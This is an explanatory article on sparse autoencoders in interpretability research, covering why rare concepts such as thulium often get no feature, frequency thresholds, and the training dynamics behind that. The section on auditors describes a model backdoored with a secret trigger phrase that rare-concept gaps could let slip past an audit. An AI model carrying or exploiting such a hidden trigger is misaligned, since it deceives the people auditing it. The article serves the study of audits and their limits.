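# Rare concepts in sparse autoencoder features, and why random samples of text miss them

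## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what makes a concept rare?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can name. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model. An SAE has thousands to millions of units, and ideally each unit responds to one recognisable thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, Arabic script, or a security flaw in code.

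SAEs find common concepts much more reliably than rare ones. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) built three SAEs for Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet and looked for units that stood for particular chemical elements. Elements that came up often in the training text almost always had one, while those that came up rarely or never did not. Thulium, a metal that few people have any reason to write about, is a convenient example of a rarely mentioned element. Its name also has no second meaning, unlike "lead", which gave Templeton and colleagues false hits when they counted mentions.

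### Activations, and concepts as directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers called the activation, often several thousand numbers long. One can picture the activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. For the token "thulium" in a sentence about lasers, the activation has to carry the information that later layers will need, such as that the word names a metal, that it is a noun, and that the passage is technical.

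Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts. It need not have a name in any human language. Most work on SAEs assumes that a model stores each concept as a fixed direction in activation space, so that an activation $h$ is roughly a weighted sum:

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

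where $\phi_i$ is the direction of concept $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly that concept is present. This is the linear representation hypothesis. In its favour, simple linear classifiers can read many concepts off activations, and adding a direction to the activations can push a model's output towards the matching concept. There are counterexamples too, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

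A space of $D$ dimensions has room for only $D$ directions at right angles to one another, and a model that can discuss thulium, Byzantine art and postal reform presumably needs far more concepts than that. The proposed explanation, called superposition, is that the model uses directions that are only nearly at right angles, because there are vastly more of those. The overlap between these directions causes interference, which means that reading off one concept's direction also picks up a little of every overlapping concept on the same token.

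Concepts can share a dimension with little interference when they are rare. Suppose two concepts share a single dimension, one represented by positive values and the other by negative values. The value is ambiguous only when both concepts occur on the same token. If each occurs independently on one token in 1,000, they occur together on one token in a million. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a readout that cuts off negative values recovers both concepts almost perfectly as they become rarer, while a purely linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained.

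Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, work out the general case for linear readers. Let $a_j$ be the direction in which the model writes concept $j$, $z_j$ its strength (between −1 and 1), and $b_i$ the direction along which one looks for concept $i$. The reading is then

$$\hat z_i = \sum_j z_j \langle b_i, a_j \rangle$$

The term for concept $i$ should have an overlap of 1, and the other terms are interference. If at most $k$ concepts are present at once, and every unwanted overlap is smaller than $\varepsilon/k$, then the interference adds up to less than $\varepsilon$. The proof shows that, for $m$ concepts, suitably scaled random directions meet this condition if the width of the space is a sufficiently large constant times $k^2 \log m$. This width only doubles when $m$ grows from a million to a trillion, but it quadruples when $k$ doubles.

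So the number of concepts active together matters much more than the total number. A concept that occurs on one token in a million adds only a millionth to the average number active. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly concludes that frequent or important concepts tend to get cleaner directions, while rare ones can overlap with less interference. This remains a hypothesis for real language models. The usual evidence for it is neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues point out that such neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

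### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE tries to undo the packing. It takes in one activation, spreads it over a very wide hidden layer in which almost every unit stays at zero, and rebuilds the activation from the few units that do not. Each hidden unit, together with its direction in activation space, is a feature (many papers say "latent"), and the number of features is the dictionary size. In the version that Templeton and colleagues trained, the encoder computes

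$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i,\cdot} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, a vector of $D$ numbers. The $D$ learned weights in the row $\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i,\cdot}$ set the pattern that feature $i$ responds to, and the learned offset $b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$ sets how closely the activation must match it. ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Feature $i$ fires on a token when $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is above zero, and its firing rate is the share of tokens it fires on.

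The decoder then adds the pieces back together:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}}$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the rebuilt activation, $F$ is the dictionary size, the vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ of $D$ learned numbers is the direction of feature $i$, and $\mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a constant vector that the decoder adds every time. Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to make the following loss small:

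$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\big[ R(\mathbf{x}) + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{x}) \big], \qquad R(\mathbf{x}) = \|\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x}\|^2, \qquad S(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{F} \|\mathbf{v}_i\|\, f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

$R(\mathbf{x})$ is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the rebuilt activation and the original. $S(\mathbf{x})$ is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the strengths of the active features, each multiplied by the length of its feature's vector, $\|\mathbf{v}_i\|$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. Without the vector length, training could make every $f_i$ tiny and every $\mathbf{v}_i$ long, which would leave the output unchanged and the penalty near zero. The penalty uses strengths instead of a count of active features, which would be more natural, because a count does not change when a strength shifts slightly and so gives training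 no gradient to follow.

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}$ stands for an average over the tokens in the SAE's training text, with every token weighted equally. If "thulium" turns up on one token in 100 million, those tokens get a hundred-millionth of the weight in the average loss.

SAE designs differ mainly in the rule for which features fire. In a ReLU SAE, like the one above, a feature fires whenever its encoder output is positive, and the penalty keeps the number of firing features small. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest outputs on each token and sets the rest to zero. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced the BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the $n \times k$ largest outputs across a batch of $n$ tokens, so some tokens can use more features than others.

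The choice of rule also affects which concepts an SAE can capture. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, show that a ReLU SAE works well only for concepts that a flat boundary can separate from everything else, and a TopK SAE only for concepts that occupy their own angular sector of the space. An SAE can miss even a common concept if the concept's shape doesn't suit the rule, so rarity is never the only possible explanation for a missing concept.

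The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructed activations explained at least 65% of the variance in the originals. The model can store one more rare concept by adding a direction that slightly overlaps with others, but even an SAE this large needs another unit, with $2D + 1$ learned parameters, to give that concept a separate feature.

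Training doesn't give features names. Researchers run text through the finished SAE, collect the passages on which a feature activates most strongly, and work out what those passages have in common. With millions of features to name, they mostly use a language model for this. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the basic method: the language model compares passages on which the feature is strong with passages on which it is weak and proposes the shared concept. Researchers then check whether that description predicts the feature's values on a set of texts. This process, called automated interpretation, depends on which passages were collected.

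### Zipf's law and the long tail

Word counts give a feel for how rare rare things are. Zipf's law, after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, is the observation that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank in the frequency list. Lestrade (2017), in *Unzipping Zipf’s law*, writes it as

$$\text{frequency}_i = \frac{C}{\text{rank}_i}$$

where $C$ depends on the text. In English the commonest word, "the", makes up about 7% of running text, so $C$ is about 0.07, and the rest is arithmetic:

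| Rank of word | Share of all words | One occurrence in about | Occurrences in a billion words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 14 words | 70,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.007% | 14,000 words | 70,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000007% | 14 million words | 70 |

By these figures, the thousand most common words make up about half of a text, and the other 999,000 make up the rest. Statisticians call such a distribution long-tailed.

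The bottom row probably overstates the word's frequency. The shares already add up to slightly more than 100% by rank one million, so the curve cannot continue this way, and in real text it falls faster. According to *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws*, the exponent for very infrequent words is larger than two, compared with one in the simple law, so among these words, one ten times further down the list is more than a hundred times rarer. The fit is also inexact elsewhere. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, tested three versions of the law on more than 30,000 books, and one version could fit over 40% of them. The simple law is still accurate enough for estimating orders of magnitude.

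The same concept can be expressed in different ways, such as "thulium", "Tm" and "element 69", and there is no agreed list of concepts to count. But Templeton and colleagues speculate that something like Zipf's law holds for features, in which case the millionth feature would represent a concept ten times rarer than the hundred-thousandth.

A tail concept occurs very rarely in a given corpus, and a head concept occurs often. No fixed frequency divides them, although researchers can measure roughly how common a concept has to be before it gets its own feature in a particular SAE. Whether a concept is in the tail depends on the corpus. Thulium is very rare in general web text but common in urology journals, where surgeons write about breaking up kidney stones with thulium fibre lasers.

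### Rare in which text?

Three easily confused bodies of text affect what an SAE can show: the language model's training data, the SAE's training data, and the analysis sample.

The language model's own training text determines whether the model has a concept of thulium. If the metal rarely appeared in that text, the model may have no direction for it, or only a faint one shared with other obscure metals. In either case, no SAE can recover a clean thulium feature.

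The SAE training data is the text that researchers run through the finished model to collect activations for the SAE. They choose it separately from the model's own training data, and the two can be quite different. Bussmann and colleagues, for instance, used a billion tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, for SAEs on two unrelated models, OpenAI's GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma 2 2B. When thulium is rare in this text, the SAE may have no feature for it, even if the model knows plenty about it. Something similar seems to have happened with the boroughs of London. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of them when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE.

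The obvious explanation for the missing boroughs is that they appear too rarely in the training text, but that text could be the SAE's or Sonnet's own. The two were very similar in that project, and Templeton and colleagues say they cannot tell how much each matters. Their result for the chemical elements has the same ambiguity.

The analysis sample is the text that researchers run through a finished SAE to find, describe or count its features. A concept's rarity in this sample does no harm to the SAE itself, so a thulium feature can work perfectly even if nobody ever sees it fire. Both Templeton and colleagues and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), a paper on TopK SAEs, count a feature as dead if it doesn't fire in 10 million tokens. A word that occurs once in 100 million tokens would appear 0.1 times on average in a sample of that size, so its feature would usually look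 dead. If the sample contains a few occurrences, perhaps all from one document, researchers may describe the feature incorrectly.

The fix depends on which of these has gone wrong. Running more text through a trained SAE can reveal a feature that the sample missed, but not one that the SAE never learned. Retraining the SAE on better text cannot supply a concept that the model lacks.

A concept can also be common in the text being analyzed but rare in the text used to train the SAE. Suppose researchers at a hospital run urology abstracts through an SAE that someone else trained on web pages. Thulium comes up often in the abstracts but rarely in the web pages. The researchers may see one feature fire strongly on hundreds of thulium passages and call it the thulium feature, when on a wider range of text it responds to lasers in general.

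### Why auditors care about the tail

People who audit language models look for harmful behaviour that ordinary testing has missed, and some of it is likely to be as rare as mentions of thulium. Templeton and colleagues found features for backdoors in code, deception, power-seeking and making bioweapons. They warned that a model can represent lying without being dishonest itself.

An SAE is often the wrong tool for a concept that an auditor already has in mind. Peng and colleagues review large evaluations in which simpler methods, such as a linear classifier on the raw activations, did as well or better. They argue that the strength of SAEs is finding concepts that nobody thought to specify. If they are right, missing rare concepts is a serious defect, because unanticipated concepts are presumably rarer on average than the ones people think to specify.

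Many kinds of bad behaviour are common. Flattery of the user, for example, would show up in almost any sample of conversations. But a model might misbehave only after a secret trigger phrase. Whoever planted the phrase would have put it into the model's training text often enough for the model to learn it. The auditor gathers the SAE training data and the analysis sample later, without knowing the phrase, so it may not occur in either.

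## How common must a concept be before it gets its own feature?

An auditor who relies on an SAE needs to know roughly how common a concept must be for the SAE to have a feature for it. Templeton and colleagues measured this for their three Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs. In each one, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature when it occurred slightly less than once per $N$ tokens, where $N$ is the number of alive (not dead) features. No one appears to have repeated the measurement on an open language model, so the figure rests on one experiment from 2024 and later work that tests parts of it.

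### The experiment

Templeton and colleagues had too many features, millions of them, to read through the list and check whether, say, every major city was on it, so they started from the concept. They gave Sonnet a short prompt that ended with the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which features fired on the last token. They took the five strongest and had Sonnet write an explanation of each from the texts on which it fired. A person then judged whether any of the five explanations identified the concept, or some part of it, as the main thing the feature responded to. For example, an explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists, *especially* Feynman, just passed, while one that mentioned him only as an example of those physicists failed.

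They did this for four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables), with 100 to 200 concepts in each. They chose concepts expressed by a single word with few other common meanings, and included both common and very rare ones. To estimate each concept's frequency, they searched text similar to the SAE training data for its name with a space on either side.

### The threshold

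In all three SAEs, more common concepts were more likely to have a feature. The probability followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of frequency, rising from low for rare concepts to nearly 100% for common ones. The frequency at which it passed 50% was similar for all four categories, so a vegetable had to be about as common as a city to have an even chance of getting a feature.

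The larger SAEs had features for rarer concepts. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive features in each SAE, the three curves roughly coincided. If $p$ is the share of tokens on which the concept's name occurs, this means that

$$P(\text{the concept has a feature}) \approx g\big(\log(pN)\big)$$

where $g$ is the same S-shaped function for every SAE and reaches one half when $pN$ is slightly below 1. The published shares of dead features are enough to work out the threshold for each SAE:

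| Features | Dead | Alive ($N$) | Even chance at slightly less than | Occurrences in a billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.03 million | 1 token in 1.03 million | 970 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 token in 2.7 million | 370 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | 1 token in 11.7 million | 85 |

The largest SAE has 32 times as many features as the smallest, but its threshold is only about 11 times lower, because almost two thirds of its features are dead. The count of alive features is uncertain because it is based on a sample of only 10 million tokens.

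A word at the largest SAE's threshold, one occurrence in 11.7 million tokens, would be about the 800,000th most common in English by the simple version of Zipf's law. In real text, where frequencies fall faster, it would rank higher. So the largest SAE has well over ten alive features for every word above its threshold. Many of these presumably stand for things that no single word expresses. Others split concepts that smaller SAEs had already found. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in the smallest SAE, two in the middle one and eleven more specific ones in the largest. The two larger SAEs also had features for new concepts, such as a nearby group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest.

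### The London boroughs

An SAE may lack a feature for a rare element because Sonnet had learned little about that element. The boroughs of London are a better test, because Sonnet could list them all and name tens of streets in many of them. The largest SAE had features for 60% of the boroughs, or roughly 19 out of 32.

Templeton and colleagues take the gap as a sign that Sonnet contains many more features than they had found, and that a larger SAE might extract them. This is plausible, but the SAEs covered only the middle layer, and Sonnet's ability to list the boroughs doesn't prove that it has a separate direction for each one at that layer. The paper gives no frequencies for the boroughs, so the missing ones may not be the rarest. Some borough names also have other meanings, so an SAE would have to separate Barking the place from the many uses of "barking" about dogs.

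### What a once-in-a-billion concept would need

If the threshold keeps falling in proportion to $1/N$, we can estimate how large an SAE a concept needs from its frequency. Templeton and colleagues conclude that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens needs about a billion alive features. By the same rule, if "thulium" appears once in 100 million tokens, it needs about 100 million alive features, between eight and nine times as many as their largest SAE had.

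An SAE with a billion alive features would need almost three billion features in total if 65% were dead, as in the largest SAE. The dead share rose with each increase in size, so the total could be higher. Anthropic has not published the length of Sonnet's activations, but if each activation had 4,000 numbers, each feature would have about 8,000 parameters, and the SAE would need more than 20 trillion parameters to analyze a single layer.

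The SAE would also need more training text. Suppose an SAE learns a feature for a concept only after the concept has appeared $c$ times in training. If the SAE has $N$ alive features, a concept just common enough to get one occurs about once in $N$ tokens, so $c$ occurrences take about $cN$ tokens. The training text needed therefore grows in proportion to the number of alive features. If $c$ were 1,000 (a made-up figure), 11.7 million alive features would take about 12 billion tokens, and a billion would take a trillion.

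The computing power needed for training scales with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so if both grow in proportion to $N$, it grows with $N^2$. Going from 11.7 million alive features to a billion is a factor of 85, so training would take about 7,000 times as much computing power, even if the share of dead features stays the same. Templeton and colleagues thought they were quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding all of Sonnet's features. They expected that finding all of them, in every layer, with their existing methods would take much more computing power than training Sonnet had.

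These are long extrapolations. The three SAEs differ by a factor of 11 in alive features, and the billion-feature estimate goes another factor of 85 beyond the largest. Templeton and colleagues also did not test the assumption that the number of occurrences is fixed. In their scaling experiments, they had to increase the number of features somewhat faster than the number of training steps to get the lowest loss for a given amount of computing power. A lab that does the same will give larger SAEs less text per feature, while someone looking for rare concepts would want more.

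### Problems with the measurement

The string search both overcounts and undercounts. Restricting it to unambiguous words should have removed most false hits, such as "lead", but the search also misses names followed by a comma or full stop, plurals, chemical symbols and other languages. Many of the SAE features respond to a concept in several languages, and some respond to descriptions that never name it, so the concept's real frequency is probably higher than the count.

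If the counts were too low by the same factor for every concept, the curve would keep its shape and the threshold would still fall as $1/N$, but the threshold would be higher by that factor. For example, if concepts actually occur three times for every match, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs about three billion alive features.

The procedure can also miss a feature that exists. The right feature might be the sixth strongest on the last token, or it might be in the top five but have a bad explanation. Either error would make the SAEs look less complete than they are, while accepting an explanation that covers only part of the concept would make them look more complete than they are.

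A more serious limitation, at least for auditors, is that every concept in the frequency measurement was a single unambiguous word. Nobody can use a text search to count how often "code that looks harmless but contains a backdoor" appears. It is also unclear what to count, since such a concept might be present on every token of a long passage or only on the line containing the backdoor. The threshold may well apply to concepts like this, but no one has shown that it does.

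### Whose rarity counts?

Because the SAE training data was so similar to Sonnet's own, rarity in either could explain why an element has no feature. Comparing the three SAEs partly separates these explanations, because all three were trained on the same model. A concept that occurs once in five million tokens is likely to have a feature in the largest SAE and unlikely to have one in the smallest. If the largest SAE has the feature, Sonnet must represent the concept well enough for an SAE to find, so the smallest SAE misses it because of its own limitations. The comparison doesn't show why larger SAEs pick up concepts in order of frequency. They might do so because common concepts appear more often in the SAE training data, or because Sonnet represents them more strongly.

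Researchers can avoid the problem by generating artificial activations without a language model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. The SAEs also had 3,200 features, with a target of 20 active at a time to match the data. When all the directions occurred equally often, a TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them, but three other designs recovered almost none. When some directions occurred more often than others, every design recovered only the most frequent ones. So rarity in the SAE training data can by itself keep a concept from getting a feature, because of how SAEs are trained.

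This result also makes the billion-feature estimate look optimistic, because these SAEs had one feature available for every direction and still missed the rare ones. But 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions is a hard case, and language models have far more dimensions.

### Evidence from other models

Work on open models supports the general pattern but doesn't measure the threshold. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, changing only the random seed. Each SAE had 32,768 features. The most frequently firing features generally appeared in all eight SAEs they compared, and the least frequently firing ones appeared in only one. Exceptions included a significant number of features that were unique to one SAE but fired more often than the shared ones.

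If the same holds for Sonnet, chance partly determines which concepts near the threshold get features. Templeton and colleagues report on one SAE of each size. A second run could have produced the same S-shaped curve with features for a different set of rare elements. A thulium feature missing from one SAE might appear in another of the same size.

*Llama Scope* (2024), which presents SAEs for Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B, reports that the features of wider SAEs fire less often. This drop is mostly arithmetic, so it offers little further support. The SAEs keep 50 features active on each token, so with $F$ features the average firing rate is at most $50/F$, which falls as $F$ grows no matter what the features stand for.

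Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a theory of which concepts an SAE recovers. They assume that the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly, with only a few concepts present in each input. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs that contain the $i$-th most common concept. They prove that a well-trained SAE with $m$ features recovers this concept whenever

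$$p_i \geq C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $m$. In words, the concept has to be more common, by some fixed factor, than all the concepts outside the top $m$ put together. The proof also requires that the number of active features suits the data and that no two concepts always occur together.

If frequency falls with the square of rank, the theorem guarantees recovery of only on the order of the thousand most common concepts for an SAE with a million features. The frequency that guarantees recovery then falls in proportion to $1/m$, the same scaling that Templeton and colleagues measured. For the simple version of Zipf's law, the theorem guarantees very little. In simulations, though, SAEs recovered many more concepts than the theorem guarantees.

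To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger SAE, and more common features were more likely to have one. On texts labelled by city, by species and by opening letters, larger SAEs generally captured the labels better, and the two largest sizes did best. Larger SAEs seem to keep most of the common concepts and add rarer ones. The experiments do not yield a threshold to compare with one over $N$. Peng and colleagues also leave for later work the study of activations from inside a language model, which Templeton and colleagues used.

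They also trained SAEs of the same size on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the features matched from one collection to another, and features common in both collections were more likely to match. The embedding model was the same each time, so this is some evidence that the SAE's training data matters separately from the embedding model's training data. The evidence is not conclusive, because SAEs differ from run to run anyway, and a concept common in two collections was probably also common in the embedding model's training data.

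One of their results suggests that frequency isn't the only factor, because a very common concept can lose its feature as an SAE grows. A small SAE had a feature for texts beginning with "a". SAEs of intermediate size had separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" but none that covered them all, and the largest SAE had the general feature again. The loss disappeared when the researchers let the smaller SAEs have more features active at once. They suspect that the sparsity penalty in Anthropic's SAEs was too strong. If they are right, a weaker penalty might have changed which concepts got features. Templeton and colleagues used the same penalty for all three of their SAEs, so their results cannot rule this out.

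One suggestive case comes from images. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, trained SAEs on the outputs of two image models for a collection of bird photographs. People had labelled the photographs with 312 attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern. For each attribute, Klotz and colleagues searched for up to three features that together fired on the right photographs. In a TopK SAE with 256 features, this worked well for cone-shaped bills and brown upperparts but failed for purple underparts, which very few of the birds have. None of the four photographs that most strongly activated the matched features showed a bird with purple underparts. Klotz and colleagues conclude that the SAE had too few examples of purple underparts to learn a feature for them.

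Rarity is a reasonable explanation, but this is a single attribute, and the SAE had fewer features than attributes to represent. It also had trouble distinguishing where colours were on a bird. When Klotz and colleagues looked for orange upperparts, three of the top four photographs showed birds that were orange underneath.

Their larger SAEs, with up to 4,096 features, did not solve the problem for bird attributes in general. With one of the image models, two of the four SAE designs matched the labels best at 256 or 512 features and got worse beyond that. All four stayed well below simple linear classifiers trained on the image model's outputs for each attribute. As with the London boroughs, the image model had information for which the SAE had no clean feature.

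## Why does training favour frequent concepts?

A feature lowers an SAE's loss only on the tokens where its concept occurs, so features for common concepts usually lower the average loss more. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) use this to model which concepts get features and how the loss falls as an SAE grows. They adapted their model from Ari Brill's 2024 model of how neural networks divide capacity among different kinds of data.

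### Sharing out a limited number of features

The model assumes that the directions of different concepts are at right angles and that each feature responds to one concept only. The loss on a token is then the sum of the losses on the concepts present. Let $p_i$ be the share of tokens on which concept $i$ occurs, and let $L_i(n_i)$ be the average loss on that concept, when it occurs, if the SAE devotes $n_i$ features to it. For an SAE with $N$ features, the expected loss is

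$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}] = \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

If training finds the best solution, it comes down to choosing the numbers $n_i$.

In the simplest case, a concept is either absent or present with a strength of 1. When concept $i$ is present and the SAE has no feature for it, the squared error is 1. With one feature, the SAE reconstructs the concept perfectly, and the only remaining loss is the sparsity penalty $\lambda$, which is less than 1. A second feature for the same concept doesn't reduce the loss further. If concept $i$ appears with probability $p_i$, its first feature therefore reduces the expected loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$. Since $1-\lambda$ is the same for every concept, an SAE with $N$ features minimizes its loss by giving one to each of the $N$ most frequent concepts.

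Suppose there are five concepts, with invented frequencies, and the penalty is 0.2. The table adds up the loss over a million tokens:

| Concept | Occurrences | Loss without a feature | Loss with a feature | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 50 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Gold | 40 | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| Copper | 20 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Neon | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Thulium | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

An SAE with no features has a total loss of 116. An SAE with three features does best by covering iron, gold and copper, which lowers the loss to 28. Covering thulium instead of copper would give a loss of 43.2. The best solution removes 110 of the 116 units of squared error, or 95%, although it misses two of the five concepts.

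Now suppose there are very many concepts and their frequencies follow a power law, $p_i = c\, i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, where $i$ is the concept's rank and $\alpha$ is positive. The first $N$ concepts each cost $\lambda$ when they occur, and the rest cost 1, so

$$\mathcal{L}(N) = \lambda \sum_{i \le N} p_i + \sum_{i > N} p_i = \lambda \sum_i p_i + (1-\lambda)\sum_{i>N} p_i \approx \lambda \sum_i p_i + (1-\lambda)\frac{c}{\alpha} N^{-\alpha}$$

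The first term is the penalty that would remain even if every concept had a feature. The second term falls as a power of the number of features. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, for example, an SAE needs four times as many features to halve this term. The loss of real SAEs also falls roughly as a power law, which fits the model.

The rarest concept with a feature has frequency $p_N = cN^{-(1+\alpha)}$. The threshold that Templeton and colleagues measured fell as $1/N$, which matches an $\alpha$ close to zero, as in the simple version of Zipf's law. But the model predicts a sharp cut-off, with a feature for every concept above it and none below, while the measured probability of a concept having a feature rose gradually with frequency. One likely reason is that real concepts vary in strength.

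### Strength counts as well as frequency

The strength of a concept is how far it moves the activation along its direction. Take a concept of strength $m$ whose direction doesn't overlap with any other, and a feature whose vector points the same way and has length 1. If the feature's value is $f$, the loss on a token with the concept is

$$(m-f)^2 + \lambda f$$

Setting the derivative, $-2(m-f)+\lambda$, to zero gives $f = m - \lambda/2$. The feature reads slightly below the true strength because a lower value reduces the penalty. With this value, the loss is

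$$\left(\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2 + \lambda\left(m - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right) = \lambda m - \tfrac{\lambda^2}{4}$$

Without the feature, the loss is $m^2$. The difference is $m^2 - \lambda m + \lambda^2/4$, which is a perfect square. Since the concept occurs on a share $p$ of tokens, the feature saves, on average,

$$p\left(m - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2 \quad \text{when } m > \tfrac{\lambda}{2}$$

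If $m$ is smaller than that, the best value of $f$ is zero, and the feature saves nothing however common the concept is. For $m = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the saving is $0.81p$, slightly more than the $0.8p$ in the table, which is the saving with perfect reconstruction.

A rare concept can therefore get a feature that would otherwise go to a common concept, if it is strong enough. In the example, copper saves $20 \times 0.81 = 16.2$. Thulium occurs a twentieth as often, but with a strength of 4.2 it would save $4.1^2 = 16.81$ and get the third feature. When the penalty is small, the saving is close to $pm^2$, so a concept that is 100 times rarer has to be ten times stronger to save as much.

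The saving is positive for any frequency above zero. The penalty for a thulium feature applies only on tokens about thulium, which are also the only tokens where the feature helps, so rarity reduces the total penalty and the total benefit in the same proportion. Even with the penalty, an SAE with unlimited features and perfect training would have a feature for every concept stronger than $\lambda/2$, including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. In practice, SAEs miss rare concepts because they have a limited number of features and their training includes too few examples of those concepts.

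Overlapping directions put rare concepts at a further disadvantage. Suppose thulium occurs on one token in 100 million, and interference from other concepts makes its feature fire wrongly on one token in a million. The feature would fire wrongly 100 times for each correct firing, and every false firing adds to the loss. Training can reduce false firings by raising the feature's firing threshold, but the feature will then miss some real mentions. The same rate of false firings does much less harm to a common concept's feature.

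### Rare concepts also take longer to learn

Even when an SAE has a feature to spare, it may not learn a rare concept in the time available. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, moves each feature's direction by a small amount at every step, in proportion to the average gradient over the tokens in the batch. Only tokens with the concept contribute to that average. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, analyse this for the decoder. For a feature that does not overlap with others and fires on a share $p$ of tokens, the error in its direction shrinks over time $t$ as

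$$e^{-\eta p t}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Removing half of the error takes 1,000 times as long for a concept that is 1,000 times rarer. If frequency is inversely proportional to rank, the slowest part of a decoder with a million features takes at least a million times as long as the fastest.

In practice, most SAEs are trained with Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's updates by the typical size of its recent gradients. This helps rare features, whose gradients are usually small. But Vafaii and colleagues show that it removes only part of the problem. Under simplified conditions, the ratio is still at least the square root of the ratio in frequency, so a millionfold difference in frequency still leaves a ratio of at least a thousand.

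The calculation assumes that the SAE can already identify which tokens contain the concept. A real encoder has to learn this at the same time and from the same few examples, so the actual delay is probably longer.

### Common concepts that take many features

A second feature for the same concept may be useful if the concept varies continuously, as a person's age or the time of year does. A model might represent the time of year as a position on a circle, which takes up two dimensions. An SAE could use a few features to cover the whole circle, or many features that each cover a short arc.

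Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on points on a circle and found that adding features kept lowering the loss slightly until there were dozens. As features were added, each one fired on a smaller arc. If a common concept such as the time of year can keep using more features in this way, giving it another feature may lower the loss more than giving a rare concept such as thulium its first.

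To see how far this could go, suppose that the loss on every concept falls as $L(n) = n^{-\beta}$, where a small $\beta$ means that it falls slowly. One more feature for concept $i$ then saves about $\beta p_i n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$. At the best allocation, this saving is the same for every concept that has features, since otherwise moving a feature from one concept to another would lower the loss. It follows that

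$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

When $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the number of concepts with at least one feature grows in proportion to $N$, as in the simple model. When $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the commonest concepts take a fixed share of the features however large the SAE is. The number of concepts found, $D(N)$, then grows more slowly:

$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

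For $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so an SAE with 100 times as many features finds only about 25 times as many concepts. The most common concept alone takes up roughly a third of the features.

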